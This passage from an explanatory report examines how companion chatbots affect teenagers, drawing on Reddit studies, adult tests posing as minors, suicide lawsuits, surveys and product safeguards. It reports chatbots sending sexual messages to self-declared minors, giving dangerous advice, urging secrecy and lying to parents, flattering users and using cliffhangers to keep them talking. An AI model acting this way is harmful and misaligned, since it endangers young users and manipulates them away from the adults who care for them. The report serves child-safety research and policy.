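| Role-play that affects identity, memory or emotions | 664 |
| Updates, subscriptions, data practices and technical failures | 584 |
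| Adolescents' particular vulnerability and reactions to restrictions | 401 |

A post could belong to several themes, and many describe benefits. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush how he felt. Other posts describe harm. One user had a panic attack when they found the site was down. Another did well in hard classes but didn't enjoy it because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. This is the kind of misplaced care that De Freitas predicted, though a single post can't show how common it is.

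Namvarpour and colleagues present overlapping themes in these accounts rather than stages, and most people in the data wrote only one post. The accounts therefore don't show whether teenagers move from comfort to attachment to dependence. Finding out would require following the same teenagers over time.

An earlier study from the same group comes closer to describing how use changes over time. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examined 318 posts from the Character.AI community on Reddit by users who said they were 13 to 17. Many said they had started using the app to cope with stress, relieve loneliness or have fun. Some later described losing sleep, skipping classes or neglecting friends, including one who stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app. Those who quit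 often did so after recognising the harm, becoming busier offline or getting annoyed by new restrictions.

The researchers compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use to identify behavioural addiction. The most common was conflict, which included 60 posts by teenagers frustrated at their own use and 40 by teenagers who put the app before everything else. Fifteen posts described quitting and going back. Only five described needing more and more use, which is what tolerance usually means in addiction. The researchers counted 22 complaints about updates as withdrawal, though some may have been grief, as with adults.

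We can't tell from either study what share of teenagers have these problems. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so teenagers who use Character.AI moderately and without problems would rarely appear. In the larger study, they also told the software to prioritise passages about dependence and distress. The 1,730 posts in the first theme therefore don't mean that 44% of teenage users feel guilty or out of control. A test suggested that about 95% of the posts the software labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but nobody checked the writers' actual ages.

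### Tests by adults posing as teenagers

Some researchers pose as teenagers to avoid having to recruit them, as Common Sense Media did in 2025 when it tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. According to Robb and Mann, the companions readily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, and one gave a recipe for napalm. Common Sense concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

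Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, later spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It also sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful.

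These groups were looking for failures and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so their rates do not show how often teenagers encounter harmful responses in ordinary use. But a product for 13-year-olds should respond appropriately when one asks about self-harm, however rarely that happens. Brewster and colleagues, who are medical researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They tested a range of chatbots with simulated teenage health crises, and companions responded appropriately less often than general-purpose assistants.

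Some users report the same failures outside tests. One account collected by Namvarpour and colleagues describes a character that kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. A better test would be to have the same conversation twice, changing only the stated age, to see whether the chatbot treats a 14-year-old differently from a 24-year-old.

Simulated users are much less informative about dependence, because an adult following a script for an hour won't lose sleep over a character or stop replying to friends. The results also go out of date, since companies change their models and Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for under-18s.

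### Three deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become emotionally attached to a companion on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had made a product that fostered dependence in children, that its characters had sexual conversations with her son, and that the company had failed to get him help when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new protections for minors. In court, it argued that its characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

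In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and considers whether it would support a legal claim, so she did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, which left the allegations neither proved nor disproved.

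Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana Peralta, who lived in Colorado, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). Her parents sued Character.AI in September 2025, alleging that she had told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that it kept the conversation going without directing her to help. The company said that it took users' safety very seriously and had invested heavily in it.

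Under American law, a bankruptcy filing like Character.AI's ordinarily pauses lawsuits against the company, but it doesn't automatically pause lawsuits against other defendants, such as Google.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking, given him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had got around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

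Both sides in the Raine case rely on the same chat records, and both could be describing them accurately, because ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline a hundred times and still given a dangerous reply another time.

### What a single case can show

Complete chat records can show that a product failed. If a child writes that he wants to die and a character changes the subject, the company can't reasonably say that its safeguards worked. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Such failures need fixing whether or not they caused a death.

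Causation is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a young person who is already in danger may talk to a chatbot more as things get worse. Chat records can show what the young person wrote and how the chatbot replied, but not everything else in their life. A civil court can still use medical records and witnesses, as well as the chats, to decide that a product probably contributed. That decision would be about one person and would not establish the risk to other users.

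Counting cases doesn't show how much an app changes the risk either. Suppose a million teenagers use an app, and 8 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 80 users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. If it raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about 88 deaths, and nobody could identify the additional eight by reading about each case. If the app prevented some deaths, the teenagers it saved would not appear in any lawsuit. To estimate the app's effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar teenagers who didn't use it.

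### The lack of experiments on minors

No randomised trial appears to have given under-18s a companion chatbot for several weeks and measured the effect on their dependence or friendships. Almost all the evidence on minors comes from surveys, online posts, tests by adults and individual cases. It is therefore reasonable to infer that teenagers are more susceptible than adults, but nobody has tested this directly.

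The effects of companion chatbots on teenagers are hard to study, partly for ethical reasons. A researcher who suspects that a warm chatbot makes people dependent can't easily justify assigning one to a 13-year-old. Replika and Nomi also officially allow only adults, which makes it harder to study the products teenagers actually use.

Asking teenagers to use AI less would be easier to justify. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with people. Researchers could run a similar trial with teenagers if their parents consented, provided they excluded anyone who relied on a chatbot in a crisis.

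Observational studies that follow teenagers over time would also help. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then make their problems worse. She and her colleagues have studied middle-school students in one state but had not published the results as of October 2026.

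Character.AI may also have created a natural experiment when it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Users who had just turned 18 could continue these chats, while otherwise similar users a few months younger lost access. Comparing the two groups' sleep, friendships and distress over the following months could show how the app had affected them, if researchers could identify the younger users who had lied about their age or moved to another app.

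## What parents and schools can see and do

A mother who follows her son on Instagram can see what he posts there. His friends can too, and one of them may tell an adult if a post is worrying. If he writes the same thing to ChatGPT, nobody he knows will see it. She may well think of ChatGPT as a homework tool, because he also uses it for that. Prothero (2026) reports in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* that nearly a quarter of American 9- to 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot about schoolwork before asking a trusted adult. From across the kitchen, she can't tell whether he is chatting about fractions or about being bullied.

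Some parents don't know that their child uses a chatbot. The Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought their own teenager did, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whom young people tell

The best figures on disclosure come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a study in the medical journal JAMA Pediatrics. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 Americans aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative survey panel, and 1,009 took part. They asked whether people had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% said they had. They then asked this group whether they had told anyone:

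| Whom they had told | Share of those who had asked a chatbot |
|---|---|
| No one | 63.3% |
| A friend | 28.0% |
| A trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor | 16.4% |

(Some had told both a friend and an adult.) About 12% of all the young people surveyed had therefore asked a chatbot for this kind of advice and told nobody.

Some of the one in eight may not be hiding anything. A 20-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a driving test may not have thought it worth mentioning, and two fifths of the weighted sample were 18 or over. McBain and colleagues also know of no comparable figure for how many young people tell their parents about seeing a human counsellor, so it is hard to say whether 63.3% is unusually high.

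Fewer than 200 people in the sample had asked a chatbot for such advice, so the 63.3% has a margin of sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. Only 23 of them were aged 12 to 14, too few for a reliable figure on the youngest. The survey didn't record which chatbot people had used, whether its advice was good or how they fared afterwards. Nearly 92% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but the researchers note that the chatbots' flattery may explain some of that.

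The practice seems to be spreading. McBain and colleagues compare their 19.2% with 13.1% in an earlier survey, which they date to 2024. But *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, which appears to describe that earlier survey, reports fieldwork in February and March 2025. If it is the same survey, the rise took about nine months, though the wording of the question also changed slightly.

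Some young people who have professional help also turn to chatbots. Among those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for advice, a higher share than in the whole sample. Their doctors may not know. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes 42 first-year psychology students who had used chatbots this way and had been in therapy at some point. Thirty-five had not told their therapist about the chatbot, although some may have started using it only after therapy ended.

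### What parents notice

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents, all about young people's use of AI for company, emotional support or role-play. A language model sorted the posts by subject, after the researchers had checked its sorting of a smaller set against their own.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
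|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think parents learn about chatbot use when it has visible effects outside the chat, such as a boy still being awake at two in the morning, or when they read the chat and something stands out, such as sexual messages. If a girl spends ten minutes telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her best friend, her parents are likely to miss it, because it has no visible effects and would not stand out in the chat.

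A simpler explanation also fits the figures. Parents usually post in these communities because something has gone wrong. A father who knows that his daughter talks to ChatGPT about her friends, and doesn't mind, has no reason to ask for advice. Some of the parents were also writing about much younger children. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what alarms parents than of how much they know.

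### When a chatbot enters a family argument

Suppose a 15-year-old's parents won't let her go to a party, and she complains to a companion app. The chatbot has only her account, which leaves out that she came home drunk from the last party. If it responds with sympathy and calls the decision unfair, she may return to the argument angrier than before, and her parents won't know that she has had advice. In the experiments on sycophancy, adults who got this kind of support became less willing to apologise.

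A chatbot can also encourage secrecy. In interviews for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers showed parents and experts who work with young people excerpts from conversations with AI companions. In one excerpt, a character told the young person, "Don't tell anyone," and in another, the character encouraged lying to parents. One parent thought the request for secrecy resembled grooming. The interviews can't show how often characters write such things.

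The most extreme claims come from a lawsuit that two Texas families filed against Character.AI in December 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024). It alleged that a chatbot had sided with a child against his parents over limits on his screen time. A court would need to see the whole conversation to judge what the chatbot had contributed to the conflict.

A less visible change, children confiding in chatbots instead of their parents, may affect more families. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, 38% of students said that AI was easier to talk to than their parents. Teenagers have always told friends things they wouldn't tell their parents, but a frightened friend can go to a teacher, and a friend's mother may overhear. If a boy first tells a chatbot that he is cutting himself, whether any adult finds out depends on him and on the company's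 safeguards.

About 9% of the parents' posts in Berkane and colleagues' sample expressed worry that AI was taking the place of people. These parents mostly feared that their children would stop confiding in them. Teenagers described a wider loss, including one who no longer told parents or friends anything and talked only to ChatGPT.

Some young people, though, had no safe adult to confide in. One teenager in the same sample had no family to turn to. Another realised while talking to a chatbot that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. The people interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* saw most value in AI support for those without a trusted confidant, and said a young person might fear being exposed when asking about gender and sexuality. A boy whose father would throw him out for being gay is safer if the chatbot doesn't report the conversation to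 his father, and better off still if it helps him find a counsellor or an aunt he can trust.

### Conversation, rules, time limits and monitoring

Of the parents' posts, 39% described restricting access, 37% described supervision such as reading chats, and 32% described talking to the child about rules or risks. Only 3% described using the chatbot with the child. The posts came from worried parents, so other families may do things differently.

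Of these methods, only conversation can reveal the unremarkable chat about a quarrel, because the child has to mention it. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Jonathan Cantor, one of the JAMA Pediatrics researchers, recommends that adults start such conversations. "What do you like about talking to it?" will probably draw out more than "Are you addicted?" It also helps if the parent has tried the app. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) used sample conversations because parents who don't know how children use chatbots struggle to imagine realistic cases. Neither Berkane and colleagues nor the JAMA Pediatrics team tested whether talking makes children safer, so the case for it is mostly that it takes little effort and can reveal what other methods miss.

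Shared rules suit problems that everyone can see. A family might agree that all phones, including the parents', charge in the kitchen overnight. This deals directly with lost sleep without anyone having to read a private chat. A child who helped write the rule may be more willing to keep it, but Berkane and colleagues did not compare families with and without such rules.

A time limit is easy to enforce on one device, but a child can easily get around it by using another. Even a short limit may not prevent attachment. One parent allowed a ten-year-old fifteen minutes of ChatGPT a day, which would keep most of the child's evening free, but participants in the British trial became attached to warm chatbots in five to ten minutes a day. In the closest thing to a test of restriction, ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became less lonely. But they had agreed to stop, and a teenager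 whose mother deletes an app may react quite differently, especially one who had nobody else to talk to.

Monitoring can reveal sexual messages or plans for self-harm that a child would never volunteer. It also gives the child a reason to move the conversation elsewhere. One parent who checked her daughter's chats knew that the girl was deleting some of them. If the girl switches to an app that her mother has never heard of, her mother will see less than before and may assume that nothing is wrong.

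The experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* mostly wanted companies to alert parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. One said no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents. Many of the parents wanted to hear about lesser problems too. Both groups preferred an alert with some context and advice to a raw transcript. These were opinions about hypothetical systems, and the researchers did not compare monitored children with unmonitored ones, so we don't know how badly monitoring damages trust. The damage probably depends on the child's age and whether the child knows about the monitoring. A nine-year-old who knows that her father looks at the tablet with her on Sundays has lost much less privacy than a 16-year-old who discovers that he has been reading her chats for months.

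### Chatbots on school devices

Schools are involved partly because they provide some of the technology students use to talk to AI. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the full results of CDT's surveys of about 800 teachers, 1,000 high-school students and 1,000 parents for the 2024–25 school year. Of students who had personal conversations with AI, 31% said they did so on a device, tool or software that their school provided.

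In the same survey, 42% of students said that "they or a friend" had used AI as a friend or companion, and 19% said the same of a romantic relationship. These figures include students who answered yes because of a friend, so the share who use AI this way themselves can be much lower. Suppose that 10% of students use AI as a companion, that they are spread randomly among groups of friends, and that every student knows what four friends do. The chance that neither a student nor any of the four friends uses AI this way is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of students would answer yes.

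Around 60% of students who said their school used AI in many ways reported companion use by themselves or a friend, compared with around 25% of those who reported few or no school uses. Lessons with AI could lead students to confide in it. The link could also arise because students reported both things themselves, and someone who uses AI all day will probably notice more of it in class and have friends who use it too.

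Students with a formal plan for a disability or special educational need may need particular attention. Half of them talked to AI at least once a week, compared with 30% of other students. Some may benefit: parents in the Reddit posts described autistic children who found it easier to talk to AI, though these were mostly young children. Schools could miss a growing dependence if they ignore this use, but blocking every chatbot could take away something useful from these pupils.

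School leaders have also reported seeing students become emotionally attached to chatbots, including 45% of those in a survey described in EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students*. That figure doesn't measure how many students are attached, because a leader who had noticed only one could answer yes. Linewize, the company behind the survey, sells digital safety products to schools.

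A school can end up with a chatbot it didn't choose. In CDT's survey, 24% of teachers said that AI had automatically appeared in an educational tool they already used. If a reading app adds a cartoon tutor that has a name, remembers pupils and tells them it missed them, the app now has some of the features of a companion. Before allowing it, staff could pose as a lonely pupil and see whether the tutor claims to have feelings or keeps chatting after the exercise ends. They could also ask the supplier to switch such features off, since experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a model's instructions strongly affect how heard people feel.

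Even an AI tutor limited to schoolwork needs to respond well when a child writes about wanting to die. *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student's Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a November 2026 lawsuit about a 13-year-old who used Google's Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook to get feedback about her mental health. The case is new and its claims are unproven, but it shows that families may hold a school's choice of technology partly responsible for a child's crisis.

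Many schools run software that scans what pupils type and alerts staff to possible danger, which can identify a child at risk who has told no one. WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* raises the problem of false alarms. These most affect pupils who can't afford their own computer, because richer classmates can have the same conversations at home without being monitored.

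### Training, referral and lessons about simulated empathy

Nearly half of the teachers in CDT's survey (48%) had received some training on AI from their school. Only 11% had learned how to respond if a student's use of AI seemed to be harming the student, while 29% had learned how to write good prompts. *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), from the American campaign group the National Parents Union, reports that 60% of teachers use AI but only 18% have had any training. The two organisations probably counted different things, but neither figure suggests that most teachers would know how to respond if AI seemed to be harming a student.

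Teachers need to know which signs to pass on, who the school's counsellor is and when to act the same day. A pupil who mentions confiding in a chatbot deserves a friendly question about how things are going, since *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) reports another association between such use and poorer mental health. A teacher can offer help without being a therapist or knowing whether the chatbot caused the trouble.

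In the National Parents Union's polls of 3,055 parents, 85% wanted schools to teach AI safety. But "responsible AI" often means something narrower than parents might assume. Holquist (2026), in *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI but Worry About Impacts*, defines it as students using AI in ways that support their education. A school could teach that thoroughly, with lessons on cheating and checking facts, without covering chatbots that tell users they love them.

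A lesson on simulated empathy could start with the teacher telling a chatbot to play a devoted friend and typing, "I had a bad day." She then tells the same chatbot to play a bored ticket inspector and types the same words. Pupils see that the affection came from the instructions, which the company behind a companion app could change at any time. They could also read chatbots' replies to a goodbye and look for cliffhangers that keep the user talking.

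Such lessons may have a limited effect on attachment. One teenager in the earlier Reddit research felt guilty about hurting a chatbot despite knowing it wasn't real. Recognising a tactic may help more than knowing that the feelings are simulated, because people seem less likely to keep talking out of curiosity once they see an attempt to manipulate them. That finding comes from adults, but a school could test it with pupils by teaching half of its classes the lesson a term earlier than the rest.

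*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, 2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in general in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These measures may reduce students' AI use at school, but they don't apply to a 13-year-old's own phone late at night, when a companion is likely to matter most to her.

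### A pupil who prefers a chatbot to her friends

In a hypothetical case, a form teacher notices 14-year-old Nadia typing to a chatbot character on her school laptop at lunch. When a classmate invites her over, Nadia says the chatbot is easier to talk to than people.

That remark is a reason to talk to Nadia, but it doesn't show that she is dependent, and neither does her fondness for the character or the fact that it has a name. The teacher would learn more by finding out what has changed. If Nadia ate with friends until a quarrel in September, her chatbot use may be a result of her isolation, and taking the chatbot away wouldn't resolve the quarrel. Other warning signs are changes in sleep, falling marks, abandoned hobbies, failed attempts to cut down, panic when the site is unavailable, and a character that tells her to keep secrets or says nobody else understands her. Several of these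 over a few weeks should worry the teacher more than one odd message. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents tended to react to single events, while experts in child development looked for patterns over time.

Suppose the teacher learns that Nadia did fall out with two friends, that she has talked to the character most evenings since, and that she sleeps normally and still sees her cousin at weekends. A modest response would fit:

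- The teacher asks her privately what she likes about the character, without mocking it.
- Staff find out whether the quarrel involved bullying, and deal with that if it did.
- Someone offers her an easy way to spend time with one or two other pupils, such as painting scenery for the school play.
- The teacher asks how she would like to involve her parents, and arranges to talk to her again in three weeks.

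The third step has some support from the Canadian trial, in which texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. However, those students were older and had just started university.

If Nadia is sleeping four hours a night and has stopped coming to school on Mondays, the teacher should refer her to the counsellor and involve her parents, unless she is also at risk at home. Her parents could begin by keeping the phone out of her bedroom, then gradually reduce her use. Deleting her chatbot character without warning might cause grief, as Replika's sudden change did among adults, and would teach her to hide the next one. If she talks about suicide or hurting herself, staff should stay with her and get professional help that day, whether or not the chatbot played a part.

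In the milder case, the teacher should check after three weeks whether Nadia is spending time with other people, as well as how much screen time she has. If she still talks to the character every evening but eats lunch with the scenery painters, the teacher can probably let her and her parents decide about the evenings. If she has cut her use in half but still speaks to nobody, she needs more help.

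## Safeguards built into products

Parents can take away a child's phone at night, but only the company behind a chatbot can change how it replies when the child says goodnight. Companies can apply safeguards when they train a model, when someone opens an account, during a conversation, after an hour of chat, in a crisis, or when a user leaves. They do most of the testing themselves, so outsiders know more about which safeguards exist than about how well they work.

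### Testing a model before release

When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. But according to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company then promised to test for sycophancy, and to hold back a model whose behaviour worried its testers even if users in A/B tests liked it.

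In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The company gives the model difficult conversations, and another language model judges whether the tested model's replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. In this test, the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable replies about 50% of the time, and the 3 October version about 97%. OpenAI then included the test in its checks on GPT-5.1.

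That is a large improvement, but 97% is less reassuring for someone who has many such conversations. Suppose that an attached user reaches 50 difficult moments in a year, and that each reply has a 3% chance of being a bad one. The chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. (The real figure could be higher or lower, since OpenAI chose hard cases and a model's failures probably cluster around particular users.)

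Judging replies one at a time can also miss a problem that builds up slowly. "I'm always here if you want to talk" is kind as a single message, but if a chatbot writes it every night to a woman who has stopped answering her friends, each reply might still pass. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained a behaviour relevant to overreliance, so the signs were scattered among ordinary chat.

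Nguyen and colleagues want companies to respond in stages when several signs of dependence recur together. For example, a user who writes once that only the chatbot understands her might get an ordinary reply. If she writes it most evenings and mentions cancelling plans, the chatbot could ask about the friend she was going to see. If she also says that she can't stop, the app could offer to set a limit or help her find a counsellor. Nobody has tested whether such a system would help, and the models in their study missed the rarest signs, which a company would most need to catch.

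OpenAI writes its own test, picks the conversations and decides what counts as a pass. INTIMA, an outside benchmark from 2025, uses 368 prompts based on 31 ways people behave towards companions. It sorts replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain a boundary or do neither. All four models in the original test reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Newer models have replaced them, so the result is a poor guide to what people use now.

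A chatbot can score high for setting boundaries without being good for people. For example, it could earn a high score by telling a grieving widower that it is a language model and cannot be his friend, even though that reply might not help him. Researchers would have to follow the people who receive such replies to find out which ones help.

### Making a chatbot less flattering without making it cold

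OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers than for adults. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 18 August 2026, says that ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk with under-18s, and should not lead them to depend on it emotionally or suggest to them that it is conscious or can feel. These rules go further than a ban on sexual role-play and are close to the opposite of xAI's instructions for its jealous companion Ani.

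OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how its models treat under-18s. The areas it names are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Emotional dependence isn't among them, so although parents can read that ChatGPT should not encourage it, they can't easily check how often it does so with teenagers.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to guide users in general towards friends, family or a mental health professional when appropriate. Such suggestions can easily become formulaic. "Have you considered talking to a friend?" is useless to someone who has just written that she has none, and irritating to someone who only wanted to complain about a minor annoyance. A more useful reply would suggest someone the user has already mentioned. If a user said on Monday that her cousin had also been through a divorce, the chatbot could ask on Thursday whether she had thought of ringing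 him.

Companies worry, with some reason, that users will find a less validating chatbot cold and leave. Many people complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more eager to return to the sycophantic AI than to the critical one.

A chatbot can be warm without always agreeing. It could write, "That sounds like a miserable evening, and I can see why you were hurt. I think your sister may have been hurt too." Training a model to do this reliably is harder, because warmer models tend to be more sycophantic.

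Making chatbots less effusive may cost companies less than they think, since the warm chatbots in the British trial lost much of their lead in engagement within a month. A company that did so would probably still lose some engagement, possibly to a rival.

OpenAI lets teenagers change ChatGPT's accent colours and voice, and describes this as a way to make it feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a relationship. That seems reasonable, though Brandt and Wang found that even generating a chatbot's picture slightly increased rapport.

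### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

ChatGPT for Teens shows on-screen cues that identify it as AI. Character.AI has used disclaimers for longer, announcing them among other changes in late 2024, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

Reminders that a companion is an AI make most sense for people who are confused about what they are talking to, such as a seven-year-old or someone losing touch with reality. Most attached users don't seem confused. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation, grief or distress. In the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew they were chatting with an AI still felt less lonely afterwards. If people can get comfort from something they know is a program, telling them again is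 unlikely to change much.

What a character writes can also undercut the label. If a character writes that it lay awake thinking about the user, that message is longer, more personal and more interesting than the banner identifying it as AI. To help users remember that the character doesn't have feelings, a company could start by training it not to say that it does.

A badly timed reminder might hurt someone who is isolated. Suppose a man writes at midnight that he has nobody else to talk to, and the app replies that he is talking to a computer program. He already knew that, and the reply may feel like a rejection from his only source of comfort. This risk is plausible but unproven. The Reddit posts show that awareness and distress can exist together, but Namvarpour and colleagues did not compare people who saw reminders with people who didn't.

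A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning users to get a permanent label, an hourly reminder, or a plain answer only when they ask whether the character is real. It would need to analyze the loneliest users separately, because a reminder with no effect on average could still make some of them feel worse. Until then, there is a good case for clear labels at sign-up and honest answers to direct questions, but a weaker one for interrupting a person in distress with reminders.

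### Restricting access by age

Character.AI has gone further than most companies by removing open-ended chat for under-18s. On 29 October 2025 it announced that the feature would end for them by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. The company called these "extraordinary steps" in a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

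Teenagers could still use other parts of the site. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes illustrated adventures in which the user chooses how the plot and characters develop. Stories with set choices give teenagers fewer chances to confide in a character, but they might still grow fond of the character and come back for it, as children do with characters in books.

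The ban only works if the company knows who is under 18. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that Character.AI only asked users for a date of birth, which they could easily fake. The company launched a new age-checking system alongside the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about it within a day. No independent study seems to have measured how many teenagers got past the checks, moved to another app or spent the time with friends instead.

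OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a teen version. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets this version, as does anyone OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. When it introduced this system in January 2026, OpenAI said the software uses signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when a person is active. Adults the software mistakes for minors can prove their age.

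Every such system has to trade missed children against misjudged adults. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18:

| Setting | Children given the teen version | Children missed | Adults wrongly given the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Lenient | 70 | 30 | 9 |

With the cautious setting, nearly half of the people in the teen version are adults, who must either prove their age or accept restrictions meant for a 13-year-old. The lenient setting inconveniences few adults but leaves 30 children with the adult product. These numbers are invented to show the trade-off between the two errors. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists age prediction among the product's remaining weaknesses.

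Other companies have set different limits on minors' access. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls, but would keep its general assistant available to them. In 2025, Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. Replika officially admits only adults, though Italy's data protection authority found in 2025 that its age checks were still deficient.

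*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for an American technology think tank, argues against blanket bans and age verification. It prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, because these don't cut children off from useful tools. This is persuasive for ChatGPT, which can still explain fractions once OpenAI has removed romantic conversation. It is less persuasive for companion apps, which sell the relationship itself. Replika would be safer for a 14-year-old if it could not claim affection, remember her secrets or ask her to come back, but mainly because it would lose much of what makes it a companion.

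### Breaks and time limits

Break reminders interrupt a long session but let the user decide whether to continue. ChatGPT for Teens has them, and Character.AI added a notification for all users after an hour of chat in late 2024. Time limits are stricter because they close the app or feature. OpenAI lets parents with linked accounts set Quiet Hours, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Character.AI.

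A reminder after an hour can easily miss a heavy user. If the timer restarts with each session, someone who uses the app for 20 minutes six times a day spends two hours on it without seeing the reminder. Someone who does see it can dismiss it with one tap. And if the character has just hinted at a secret, as some companions did in the farewell audit, the app shows a reminder to stop right after giving the user a reason to continue.

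These tools are probably better at preventing lost sleep than attachment. Quiet Hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. would help a boy who stays up talking to ChatGPT get more sleep, but they would not stop him from growing attached to it during the day.

There seems to be no independent trial of break reminders on companion apps. A company could run a trial quite cheaply by showing reminders to a random half of its adult users. The trial should measure total time over several weeks as well as the length of the interrupted session, because a user might leave after a reminder and come back an hour later.

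### Crisis messages and alerts to parents

When a user writes about suicide, many chatbots show a helpline number or a link. Character.AI introduced a link to an American suicide helpline, and Giella reports that in 2026 the company outlined further measures to direct people in danger to support and monitor conversations more closely. A link can help someone who is willing to call, but it does little for a user who closes it and returns to a character that continues the story, so the chatbot's replies after the link appears also need testing.

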